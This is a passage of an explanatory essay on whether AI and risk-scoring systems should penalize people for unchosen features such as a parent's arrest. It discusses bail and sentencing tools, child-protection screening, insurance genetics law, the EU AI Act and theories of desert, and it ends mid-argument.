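# Should an Aligned AI Penalize People for Predictive Features They Did Not Choose?

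## What does it mean to penalize someone for a feature they did not choose?

Courts, lenders, insurers and child protection agencies often base decisions about a person on a forecast, such as whether a defendant will return for trial, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a child is likely to come to harm. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report from the US Computing Community Consortium, dates the statistical prediction of reoffending to the 1920s and automated credit scoring to the middle of the last century. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules written by people, has since extended the practice to hiring, medicine and public services.

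The forecast draws on recorded facts about the person, called features. Some features record what the person did, such as missing a court date, while others record what happened to them or around them, such as a parent's arrest or an inherited illness. The second kind are called unchosen features because they did not result from the person's own choices, but they may still help a model predict. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) raised the use of unchosen features as a possible objection to COMPAS, a risk score that many US courts use, since its inputs included having a family, social circle or neighborhood with more crime. Leaving such features out may make a system predict less well, but using them may mean that some people go to jail who would have gone home if they had had different parents.

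### From a record to a decision

Developers build a predictive model from past cases. In bail decisions, for example, the model might predict failure to appear, which means that a released defendant misses a hearing. They collect records of past defendants' features and whether each defendant missed a hearing, then fit a formula that gives more weight to the features that went with missed hearings more often. For a new defendant, the formula gives an estimated probability, say 0.7. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out, that estimate can be accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it miss a hearing, even if this defendant does not.

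The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool for decisions about release before trial, is simple enough to work out by hand. *How the PSA Works*, from the tool's publisher, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists four features behind its score for failure to appear: a pending charge, a prior conviction, a missed court date in the past two years, and an older missed date. According to *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), the pending charge, the conviction and the older missed date add one point each, while a single recent missed date adds two and two or more recent ones add four. A defendant with a conviction and one recent missed date therefore has three points out of a possible seven. The tool converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6, and a locally written table, the Release Conditions Matrix, matches each score to conditions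 of release.

The points come from past data. Stanford Law School (2019) quotes a Dr. Lowenkamp, who says the points began as odds ratios from logistic regression, which the developers then rounded. Logistic regression is a standard method for estimating how much each feature matters while the others stay fixed. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event with and without a feature. If 20 in 100 people with the feature miss their hearing and 10 in 100 without it do, the odds are 20 to 80 with the feature and 10 to 90 without it, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

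Even the PSA, a short and fairly cautious tool, relies on age, which defendants do not choose. It adds two points to the separate score for new arrests if the defendant is under 23. None of its features concerns the defendant's family, and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that the tool does not rely on race, ethnicity or geography.

To turn a risk estimate into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, the level of risk above which the adverse decision follows. A lower threshold means detaining more people who would have come to court anyway, while a higher one means releasing more people who will not come. Choosing a threshold therefore requires judging how many unnecessary detentions are worth accepting to prevent one missed court appearance. That judgment depends on how harmful each error is, which cannot be determined from the data.

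### An invented court

In this invented example, a court has 1,000 defendants, 400 of whom have a parent with an arrest record. Of those 400 defendants, 200 have missed an earlier court date themselves, compared with 100 of the other 600. The model uses only these two features.

| Parent arrested | Missed an earlier date | Defendants | Risk of failing to appear | Threshold of 15% | Threshold of 25% |
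|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 500 | 10% | Released | Released |
| Yes | No | 200 | 20% | Detained | Released |
| No | Yes | 100 | 30% | Detained | Detained |
| Yes | Yes | 200 | 40% | Detained | Detained |

The risk starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points for the parent's arrest and 20 for the missed date. Suppose too that the estimates are accurate, so nobody can dismiss the parent's arrest as noise. Of the 200 defendants in the second row, 40 would fail to appear.

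With a threshold of 15%, the court detains 500 people, including the 200 in the second row, who have never missed a court date. They are in jail solely because a parent was arrested. Otherwise their estimate would be 10% and they would go home. If released, 160 of them would have come to court. With a threshold of 25%, the court detains 300 people, all of whom have missed a court date, and releases those 200.

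Real courts should not jail someone based on a score alone. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) says that the release matrix should never include detention or financial conditions. The example of the invented court departs from that advice to keep the arithmetic short.

### Using a feature and penalizing someone for it

A model uses a feature when its estimates depend on that feature. Penalizing someone for a feature means giving them a worse decision than they would have received if the feature had been different and the rest of their record the same. "Penalize" here does not imply blame or ill will.

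In the last column of the table, the model still uses the parent's arrest, which raises the estimate of all 400 people who have that feature by ten points. But the court penalizes none of them for it. Half are released with or without the feature, and the other half would be detained even without it, because their estimate would still be 30%. The court penalizes a person for the feature when the threshold falls between the estimate they get with it and the one they would get without it. A threshold of 35%, although more lenient overall, would therefore bring the penalty back. The court would then release the 100 people at 30% and detain the 200 at 40%, who differ from them only in having a parent who was arrested.

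The definition is awkward for people in the bottom row. At the 15% threshold, either feature alone would put them in jail, so strictly the court penalizes them for neither feature individually. It seems better to say that the court detains them for the two together, and that the missed date would have been enough.

It also matters what lies on the other side of the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines that a score which wrongly flags more Black inmates than white ones decides who gets helpful services instead of who stays in prison, and reports that the complaint of unfairness then seems to fall away. If the invented court used its estimates to offer people a ride to the courthouse, the 200 with an arrested parent and a clean record would gain from the very fact that now puts them in jail. (Strictly, the 500 in the top row would then be worse off for having parents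 with no record, though a missed ride is a small grievance next to a night in a cell.)

Removing a feature from the model does not always remove its influence. Suppose the court excludes the parent's arrest but adds the defendant's neighborhood. If arrests cluster by neighborhood, the neighborhood becomes a proxy, which is a permitted feature that stands in for an excluded one because the two are correlated. The missed court date is also a partial proxy, since half of the defendants with an arrested parent have missed one, compared with one in six of the rest. CCC divides such a record into circumstance, which is beyond a person's control, and effort, for which the person is responsible. It adds that the line between them is hard to draw in practice, partly because circumstances shape people's incentives to make an effort.

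### Unchosen, unchangeable, uncontrolled, protected

People who object to features like the parent's arrest often call them "immutable", a word that covers several different complaints. *Against Immutability* (Clarke, 2015), a study of American discrimination law, notes that it can refer to traits a person did not choose, traits a person cannot change, or traits no one should have to change. The first two differ in the case of a criminal record, since the person may have chosen the crime but cannot now undo it. The same is true of the missed court date in the example, at least if the defendant simply stayed at home. Citizenship can be unchosen but changeable, since people acquire it at birth and some later naturalize elsewhere.

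In Clarke's account, the closest legal parallel to penalizing someone for a parent's arrest is *Weber v. Aetna*, a 1972 US Supreme Court case. A workers' compensation scheme had denied death benefits to a man's children because they were born outside marriage. The Court said that penalizing children for what their parents did was unjust and also ineffective at deterring parents. Its objection was that the children were not responsible for their parents' conduct, and it did not depend on whether they could later change their status.

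A feature can change without being under the person's control. Research on algorithmic recourse, which looks for steps that a rejected applicant could take to get a better answer, makes this distinction. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) treats race as immutable, a bank balance as something the person can act on directly, and a credit score as something in between, because it changes only as a result of other changes. A parent's arrest record may also belong in that middle group, since a court might seal it but the defendant cannot. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) argues that one applicant may be able to change a feature, such as income, that another cannot, and that a system should ask people which features they can change before it advises them.

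Papers in this literature differ on whether a person's past record can change. *ElliCE* (2026) groups "historical records" with demographic traits as things nobody can modify. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) assumes, in its experiments on COMPAS data, that defendants can change their number of prior offenses, but only downward. That is an odd assumption about past events, though less odd about a file whose entries may expire. The PSA falls between the two. It gives a missed court date two points while it is recent and one point after two years, so the weight shrinks with time whatever the defendant does. Whether a record can change from now on is the right question for someone giving advice, but answering it does not show whether the person chose the conduct behind the record.

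The law restricts decisions based on protected attributes, whether or not people chose them. US federal employment law, as Clarke lists it, covers race, sex, national origin, age, disability and genetic information, but also religion, military service and union affiliation, and Kentucky protects smokers. The federal list does not include a parent's arrest, and employers may select for intelligence, which some people consider innate. Religion is the usual example of a protected trait that people can choose, and people do convert, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* observes that most people neither choose nor control their religion. Some believers may therefore have chosen their faith while others inherited it.

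"Unchosen" is also imprecise, because choice and control are different things and a person can have one without the other. Two cases adapted from that entry show how. One defendant decides to skip court on a day when a flood has already closed every road, so she chooses an absence she could not have prevented. Another dithers over whether to go until the last bus has left. He had control, but he arguably never chose to miss the hearing. A court file would show the same failure to appear for both, and for a third defendant who was in hospital. Binns notes that some features are easy to classify as chosen or unchosen, but that more often the data lack the facts needed to decide. The parent's arrest is a clearer case, since the defendant neither chose nor controlled it.

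### Three moral positions, and what "aligned" adds

Moral philosophers have offered at least three ways to judge what the court does to the 200.

Desert is what a person is owed, good or bad, because of something about them or their conduct. On a desert-based view, a worse decision about someone is unjust unless they deserve it. The fact that makes them deserve it is called the desert basis. According to one influential but disputed principle, people must be responsible for that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* traces this principle to John Rawls, among others.

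The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes consequentialism, in the broad sense, as the view that a decision, or a general rule for making decisions, should be judged only by its results. In the usual version, the right choice has the best overall results, counting the effects on defendants, their families and everyone else a missed hearing would affect.

Luck egalitarians believe it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. They commonly distinguish brute luck, which happens to a person regardless of their choices, from option luck, which results from a gamble the person knowingly took.

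A human judge could stop at the question of which view is right. With an AI system, someone must also decide whose values it should serve, because an aligned system is one that acts on the values it is meant to serve. Suppose the model estimates every risk correctly and applies the 15% threshold without error. In a county that cares only about attendance, it does what the county wants. The same model would be misaligned in a county that has adopted a side constraint against jailing anyone for a parent's record, meaning a limit that a decision must respect whatever would be gained by breaking it. And if the first county's values are themselves unjust, following them does not make the detentions right.

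This is more pressing here than it would be with one judge, because a threshold applies to all 200 at once. A judge who holds a parent's record against a defendant does so in one courtroom, and another judge may not. CCC notes that previously idiosyncratic errors become systematic at this scale, and it counts who gets to decide how algorithms are designed and deployed among its main concerns about fairness. With a general AI system, such as an assistant that a caseworker consults, the values may come from training and written instructions, and there may be no single threshold for anyone to inspect. In either case, the people who set the policy are rarely detained under it.

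## Where are such features used, how well do they predict, and what does the law allow?

The risk tool COMPAS asks about crime in a defendant's family and neighborhood, and Binns criticized it for this. But based on what its developer has published, the answers about family probably don't affect the risk score.

### What COMPAS asks and what it scores

Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, reviewed the questionnaires and scoring sheets behind several American risk instruments. A 2011 version of COMPAS has 137 questions. Some ask whether the defendant's parents, siblings or partner were ever arrested, and whether a parent had a drug or alcohol problem or ever went to jail or prison. Others ask about crime in the neighborhood and whether the defendant's friends or relatives there have been victims. Karp calls it "morally repugnant" to treat knowing a victim as a sign of risk.

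COMPAS turns the answers into two kinds of scale. Risk scales predict an outcome, such as a new offense. Need scales describe problems that a probation officer might work on, such as drug use or poor schooling. The questions about relatives feed a need scale called Family Criminality, and those about the neighborhood feed one called Social Environment. Neither scale is among the inputs that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, lists for its risk scores. In a guide for practitioners, Northpointe (2011) describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five things: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with education and work. For general reoffending, it lists criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early delinquency. Karp, using the 2019 edition of the guide, finds no mention of associates in any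 risk scale. Outsiders cannot check whether associates count, because the company treats the formula as a trade secret.

Age, which people do not choose, does affect the risk score. Northpointe describes it as among the best predictors of violent reoffending and gives an example. A man of 51, first arrested at 33, has two prior arrests for assault and one each for domestic violence, a violent property offense and a weapons offense. His score falls in the third of ten bands, which is considered low risk. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, with the same violent record, his score would fall in the eighth band, which is considered high risk.

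The need scales still matter because judges see them. Northpointe labels Family Criminality "Unlikely", "Probable" or "Highly Probable". The scale has six items and totals that run from 6 to 12, so each "yes" presumably adds one point. On the company's combined table of norms, a total of 8 is "Probable" and 9 is "Highly Probable". A defendant whose father was arrested and jailed, and whose mother was also arrested, would then have three "yes" answers and be labeled "Highly Probable". A sample report with these labels is titled "Risk Assessment". Northpointe does not use need scales to predict reoffending directly, but Karp quotes Wisconsin judges and lawyers who read them as predictions, and thinks the layout of the reports makes this mistake more likely. A judge who reads them that way could give someone a longer sentence for a parent's arrest even though the arrest never entered the risk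 formula.

### Instruments that score the family directly

Other tools count a relative's criminal record directly in the score. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), apparently the most widely used tool in American presentence reports, has 54 equally weighted items. According to the Idaho scoring guide that Karp reproduces, a defendant gets a point if a parent, sibling, spouse or other close relative has a criminal record or an established pattern of crime. The Ohio Risk Assessment System, which Indiana and Texas have adapted, adds a point if the defendant's parents have a criminal record. The Offender Screening Tool includes items on parents' and siblings' records, whether a biological parent raised the defendant, and whether the defendant suffered or witnessed domestic violence as a child.

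One point out of 54 will make no difference to most people, but it will put someone over a cutoff if their other answers leave them one point short. That person is penalized for a relative's record in the same sense that the invented court penalizes its 200.

### How much a relative's record predicts

The best direct figure comes from Northpointe, which tested each need scale on 6,485 people about to leave California prisons on parole. For each step up the ten-step Family Criminality scale, the hazard of returning to prison (the rate at which people returned at any given time) rose by about 4%. The fitted coefficient was 0.043, so the hazard at the top of the scale was e^(9 × 0.043), or about 1.5, times the hazard at the bottom. For the education and work scale, the ratio was about 2.5. Of the eleven scales tested, only Social Isolation predicted return to prison less well than Family Criminality.

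Even that modest figure probably overstates the family record's predictive value. The outcome was a return to prison for a technical violation, a breach of parole conditions that may involve no crime. Northpointe also tested each scale separately, without controlling for the person's own record. In the same sample, people with higher Family Criminality scores tended to have been younger at first arrest (a correlation of −0.19) and to have slightly more prior arrests (0.09). Some of the 4% may therefore reflect the parolees' own criminal history, which a court would already know.

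Researchers usually judge a whole instrument by its area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the instrument gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect instrument gets 1. In Northpointe's own studies, the COMPAS risk scales had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74. The figures Karp collects for scales that measure attitudes are much lower: 0.57 for Criminal Thinking in two large COMPAS studies, 0.57 for the attitude section of the LSI-R in Hawaii, and 0.50 and 0.58 for that section in two other samples.

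These figures are only for attitudes. Karp concludes more broadly that items about attitudes, family and friends correlate only weakly with reoffending, have not been shown to cause it, and have made instruments less accurate. A likely reason for the lost accuracy is equal weighting, because a nearly uninformative answer adds noise to the total when it counts for as much as a conviction. A model that learns its weights from data could give that answer a weight close to zero and lose little, so Karp's finding applies more strongly to checklists than to machine learning.

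The parent's arrest in the invented court is much more useful than this. Of the court's 1,000 defendants, 200 would miss their hearing and 800 would come, so there are 160,000 ways to pair a defendant who would miss with one who would come. Counting ties as half, the model with both features ranks 111,000 of those pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.694. The model with only the missed court date ranks 105,000 correctly, for an AUC of 0.656, so the parent's arrest adds about 0.038. The example deliberately makes the feature this predictive because the moral question is hardest when the feature improves predictions.

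### The constitutional arguments

American law has no general rule that keeps a relative's record out of a risk score. Many states forbid judges from considering race, gender, religion or wealth when they set a penalty, but Karp notes that many of those states have no ban on considering family history.

*Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr 2013, published in the Stanford Law Review in 2014) makes the best-known case for a constitutional limit. At least eight states then had judges consult risk instruments at sentencing. Most of the instruments included gender, age and employment, and some added family background or neighborhood, but almost none included the crime for which the defendant was being sentenced.

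Starr's legal argument depends on how closely courts examine a classification. For most features, including age and marital status, the government needs only a reasonable connection between the feature and a legitimate aim. For gender it must show a strong connection to an important aim, and Starr argues that Supreme Court cases on poor defendants require a similar showing for features that track poverty. Under that stricter test, the Court has repeatedly held that the government cannot justify unequal treatment by a generalization about a group, even when the data support it. If the invented court's table had used gender instead of the parent's arrest, its accuracy would not have been enough to justify it.

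Starr then argues that the data are not good enough anyway. An instrument can estimate the average reoffending rate of people who share a defendant's features fairly well and still say little about what that defendant will do. There is no good evidence that the disputed features improve prediction by more than a trivial amount. And a judge choosing between one year in prison and two needs to know how much the second year would change the defendant's risk, which no instrument estimates. (The same gap exists in bail, where a text message reminder might reduce the risk that a cell removes.)

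Defenders reply that judges have always guessed at risk, often from the same facts, so a score merely makes the guess more accurate. Starr answers with a small experiment in which subjects recommended sentences for two defendants who had committed versions of the same crime. Subjects who saw no risk scores tended to punish the lower-risk defendant more, because the facts made that defendant slightly more blameworthy. Those who saw the scores tended to punish the higher-risk defendant more. The cases were hypothetical and Starr calls the results tentative, but they suggest that a score changes how much weight judges give to risk, as well as how accurately they estimate it.

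Courts have not gone as far as Starr would like. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing, as long as they received written warnings about its limits and did not let the score determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took gender into account, but the court accepted this because it made the tool more accurate. His objection was based on due process, however, and Starr's argument relies on equal protection.

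Karp considers scoring a defendant for a relative's crimes "kin punishment", like the rule in the Code of Hammurabi that a builder's son dies if a house his father built collapses and kills the owner's son. Karp proposes that courts read equal protection to bar evidence of family criminal history at every stage of a criminal case. Questions about criminal friends trouble Karp less, because they probably do not violate due process and choosing such friends arguably shows something about a person. But the family items in COMPAS and the LSI-R also cover spouses, whom people usually choose. Karp would exclude those too, so the objection cannot rest entirely on the defendant's lack of choice. It seems to be about holding one person accountable for what another did.

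### Child protection: the Allegheny tool

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh, has used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help screen reports about children. When someone calls the hotline, the tool uses county records about the people named in the call to score the report from 1 to 20. A worker then decides whether to open an investigation.

Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) built the second version of the tool and describe it in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. They had 451 candidate features for each child, from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records. They trained the model on 70% of 45,801 past cases that the county had investigated. They used LASSO, a form of regression that drops features that add too little to the prediction, and it kept 126. The AUC was about 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black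 children and 0.77 for others. A referral that scores above 17 and involves a child of 16 or under goes to investigation unless a supervisor overrides this in writing.

Each step on the scale represents 5% of the children in the developers' data, so scores of 18 to 20 belong to the top 15%. But 24% of referrals met the high-risk rule. Much of the gap must come from giving the whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, a critic of the tool, gives the example of a call about a 5-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings, aged 10 and 15, have scores of 10 and 18. The worker sees a high-risk family. The 5-year-old did not choose to have a teenage sibling, and only the county and its developers chose how to combine the scores.

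It is harder here than in the bail court to say whose choices matter. The tool includes flags for whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, regardless of how the case ended. A father's night in jail ten years ago may have resulted from his own conduct, but the child who might lose him and a grandmother in the same house did not choose it. In the data the ACLU examined, 65% of referred households with at least one Black member had the jail flag, compared with 40% of other referred households. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27% and 9%.

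The flags add very little to the tool's accuracy. When the ACLU retrained the model without the juvenile probation data, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing every "ever in" flag lowered the AUC by the same amount. This 0.002 drop is about a nineteenth of the accuracy that the parent's arrest adds in the invented court.

A small loss of accuracy can still change the decision for many families. Without the juvenile probation data, the share of affected families that the model labeled high risk fell by more than 10%. Two models with nearly equal AUCs rank people about equally well overall, but they may pick out different people. A small loss also doesn't show that the flags carry no information, because the ACLU had roughly 800 variables, many of them correlated, and a retrained model can recover much of what it lost from other records. Among referrals naming five or more people, removing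 the "ever in" flags narrowed the gap in recommended investigations between Black and other households only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

The tool's use of disability has attracted the most legal attention. The ACLU found people in the county's data whose features were identical except that, for some, the alleged perpetrator had a history of behavioral health care. The people with that feature scored up to three points higher. This comparison is almost exactly the test for a penalty in the invented court, and three points would move a family from 15, where workers have full discretion, to 18, where investigation is the default. The county defended the practice to the Associated Press (2023), saying that disability data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. The ACLU found that the model did almost as well without the behavioral health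 data. Both claims can be true, because a feature can predict well alone but add little to a model that already has hundreds of others. The county's point about support is weaker, because a possible need for help is a reason to offer help, and the high-risk rule makes investigation the default instead.

*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the county's human services department, explains that versions of the model after the first predict only removal from the home. The agency and the courts decide when to remove a child. If they have removed children of disabled parents too readily in the past, disability will predict removal, and the model will look accurate because it has learned that pattern.

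The developers saw this danger and compared the scores with hospital records. Children in high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for injury and 1.46 times the odds for an injury suggesting abuse. This is evidence that the score reflects harm as well as agency habits. Vaithianathan and colleagues also looked at cancer, which abuse does not cause and the score should therefore not predict. For all children together, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. But for children who were not Black, the odds ratio was 1.68 and statistically significant, higher than the 1.60 for abusive injury in the same group. The developers concluded that the tool identifies only the risk of abuse-related injuries, but their cancer result for children who were not Black does not quite support that.

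The latest evidence on race favors the tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) find that introducing it reduced the gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool. The ACLU cites earlier work which found that call screeners who overrode the tool produced smaller racial gaps than they would have by always following it. The findings are compatible because the first compares outcomes with and without the tool, while the second looks only at how screeners used it.

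The tool still appears to be in use, since the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense. The page says the tool estimates the likelihood of "harm" within two years. The third version, in use when the ACLU wrote about it, again includes diagnoses of particular mental disorders, most of which the developers had left out of the second version for technical reasons, the ACLU reports.

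Federal law offers no special protection to a child whose father has been in jail, but the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids state and local agencies to discriminate because of disability. According to Youth Today, the Justice Department under President Biden opened an investigation into the tool's treatment of disabled parents, and the county would not answer detailed questions about it. In the spring of 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by a disabled couple whose child the county had removed. The defendants are all people, according to NCCPR (2026), the blog of an advocacy group that opposes the tool, but the family's lawyers say a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk."

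### Insurance: a parent's illness

Some unchosen features are much stronger predictors than anything in the criminal justice tools. A child of someone with Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder caused by a single gene, has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Most family illnesses are far less predictive, but insurers have long asked about them. American law has a rule specifically about family medical history.

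The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums, and bars employers with 15 or more workers from using it in hiring, firing or pay. Under the Act, genetic information includes a person's own genetic test results, those of relatives, and the fact that a relative has a disease. A health insurer therefore may not charge a healthy woman more because her father has Huntington's. If she develops the disease herself, the Act no longer stops the insurer from charging her more for it, but the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars health insurers from pricing most policies by illness.

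Neither law covers life insurance, and the 2008 Act doesn't cover disability or long-term care insurance either. A life insurer may ask the same woman about her father and, in most states, may refuse her or charge her more because of the answer. The usual defense is that people buy life insurance voluntarily and know more about their health than the insurer does. If insurers had to ignore family illness, people who expected to die early could buy large policies at ordinary prices, premiums would rise, and healthier customers might leave. Health insurance faces the same pressure, so the difference in treatment probably has more to do with a judgment that everyone needs medical care but not everyone needs life insurance.

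Several governments have since moved to close the gap, mostly for genetic tests. Florida passed a law in 2020 that stops life, disability and long-term care insurers from using test results to set prices or refuse cover. Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it an offense to require someone to take a genetic test, or to disclose its results, as a condition of a contract. The country's Supreme Court upheld the act in 2020. Australia's life insurers have voluntarily limited their use of tests since 2019. In 2024 the Australian government announced that it would replace this arrangement with a statutory ban, and it introduced a bill in November 2025.

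The Florida and Canadian laws define genetic information by reference to a laboratory test, so an insurer may still ask about a parent's illness. Oddly, the insurer of the woman whose father has Huntington's may use his diagnosis, a cruder predictor, but may not demand the test that would show with near certainty whether she will develop the disease. Under Britain's voluntary code, insurers may ask about family history but not about most predictive tests, with an exception for Huntington's tests in life policies above £500,000. An applicant may also volunteer a good result to offset a bad family history.

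Allowing the family history while banning the test is easier to understand as a way to protect people's decision about whether to be tested. It would make little sense as a way to spare people penalties for what they did not choose, because they choose neither their genes nor their parents. Congress wrote the 2008 Act partly because people were avoiding tests, and research that involved them, for fear of what an insurer or employer might do with the results.

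### Europe: rules for the system

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and their uses instead of listing forbidden features. Article 5(1)(d), which has applied since February 2, 2025, prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, behavior or economic situation. The prohibition does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

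The preamble to the Act gives examples of characteristics that should not be enough on their own: nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. A parent's arrest would fit on that list. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the prohibition does not cover, among other things, predictions about places, companies or administrative offenses.

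The word "solely" greatly limits the prohibition. A tool that predicted crime from only parents' arrests and neighborhood would be illegal. If its makers added the person's own convictions, the Act would probably classify it as "high-risk" and permit it subject to conditions, and the tool could still use the parents' arrests. A European version of the invented court might avoid the prohibition altogether because it predicts missed hearings, and missing a hearing is not a crime everywhere.

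The high-risk category also covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep records and make human oversight possible. None of these duties forbids the use of a particular feature. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as these, and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until December 2027, European lenders and insurers have to look mainly to older law on data protection and discrimination.

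### Do the rules track lack of choice?

Putting some of these rules side by side, with a few from neighboring areas of law, makes it possible to check.

| Feature | Did the person choose it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's arrest | No | No general ban in US risk scores |
| Parent's illness | No | Banned in US health insurance, mostly allowed in life insurance |
| Sex | No | Banned in EU insurance pricing since 2012 |
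| Age | No | Allowed in US health insurance, with older adults paying up to three times as much as younger ones |
| Smoking | Largely | Allowed in US health insurance, at up to one and a half times the price |
| Abstract beliefs | Often | Banned at US sentencing unless they bear on the case |
| Type of car | Yes | Not enough for an AI prediction of crime in the EU |

The first four rows list features people do not choose, yet the rules for them differ, so lack of choice does not explain the law. U.S. health insurers, for example, may charge a 60-year-old more for her age but not for her father's illness. The law also limits the use of the features in the last two rows, although people choose their cars and, to some extent, their opinions. Karp explains that the First Amendment protects beliefs for nearly the opposite reason, which is that people should be free to hold them. It therefore keeps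 a defendant's abstract beliefs out of sentencing unless they have some connection to the case.

Whether a feature was chosen does affect some details of the law. Smoking is one of very few facts about an individual that American health insurers may still use to set premiums, and people often defend the surcharge by saying that smokers can quit. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects someone who has recovered from a drug addiction but generally not someone who is using illegal drugs now. The Weber decision on children born outside marriage comes closer than anything else here to a rule against penalizing people for unchosen features, but the Supreme Court has never turned its reasoning into a general protection for such features.

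Several other concerns fit the pattern better. People have long been treated as inferior because of their sex, but not because they are young, since everyone who is old has been young. People also need health care in a way that they don't need a large life insurance policy. The European rule on crime prediction reflects the principle that police should judge people by their actual behavior, which would exclude judging them by a car they chose as well as by a birthplace they didn't choose. Philosophers' theories of what makes discrimination wrong would organize these concerns differently, but legislators seem to have acted on several of them at once.

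So American law would probably let the invented court keep using the parent's arrest. The defendants in the second row of its table would have a stronger legal complaint if the court had jailed them for their opinions.

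## Can anyone deserve a worse decision because of an unchosen feature?

The 200 defendants in the second row of the invented court's table have never missed a court date, and many people would say that they don't deserve to be in jail. That is a complaint about desert. It is strongest when a court is punishing someone, so sentencing is an easier place to start than bail. Suppose a judge sentences two burglars who have the same record and committed equally serious burglaries. One gets a longer sentence because a parent's arrest raised his risk score. The desert-based objection goes like this:

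1. A court may impose a burden on someone as punishment only if the person deserves it.
2. A person can deserve punishment only on the basis of their own conduct.
3. A parent's arrest is not the person's own conduct.
4. So a court may not lengthen a person's sentence because of a parent's arrest.

Under Premise 1, courts may not punish people more than they deserve, but they may punish them less. A judge who accepts the premise can therefore still show mercy.

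### What can make someone deserve punishment

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard account of desert in a 1963 essay, "Justice and Personal Desert". According to Feinberg, whom Babcock quotes, anyone who deserves something does so because of a "possessed characteristic or prior activity". Which characteristic or activity can serve as this basis for desert, or "desert basis", depends on the treatment. A good paper can make a student deserve a high grade, and an employer's negligence can make an injured worker deserve compensation, but the injury would not make the worker deserve a high grade. Similarly, a parent's arrest might be a desert basis for sympathy, but the argument fails if it is also one for punishment.

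Feinberg also held that a desert basis must be a fact about the person who deserves something. This requirement is weaker than it seems, because having a parent who was arrested is a fact about the defendant, and so is having a 20% risk of missing a hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the example of an innocent man whose punishment would have good consequences. That is a fact about him, but he plainly doesn't deserve to be punished for it.

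Premise 2 excludes such facts by relying on the principle that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. This is probably false as a general rule. The philosopher Fred Feldman gives the counterexample of diners who get sick from spoiled food at a restaurant. They deserve compensation, although they aren't responsible for being poisoned. Similarly, a sick child deserves care from his parents without being responsible for his illness. But both examples are about deserving something good, so someone who accepts them can still say that nobody deserves punishment for what they aren't responsible for, which is all premise 2 requires. Most people already accept this about defendants who were insane at the time of the crime.

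Kelly (2018), in *Desert and Fairness in Criminal Justice*, rejects premise 1, arguing that what an individual wrongdoer morally deserves does not and should not determine criminal sanctions. Sanctions depend on general standards, which partly reflect how urgently a society wants to reduce each type of crime. Kelly also doubts judgments of desert where disadvantaged groups are more likely than others to face sanctions at all. That doubt is relevant to a parent's arrest record, which partly reflects where police looked for crime. If Kelly is right, premise 1 must be replaced, though a weaker version might be enough. Even a system that ignores moral desert can limit punishment to what a person's own offense makes them liable to, and that limit would rule out punishing a defendant more harshly because of a parent's arrest.

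### An objection to prediction itself

The argument seems to count against using chosen features too, which its supporters may not want. Suppose the judge had lengthened the burglar's sentence because the burglar once chose to skip a court date. The judge would be adding the time because people who skip court dates tend to reoffend more often, not to punish him for skipping court. He would therefore serve the extra time for a crime he hasn't committed, and choosing to skip court doesn't make him deserve that.

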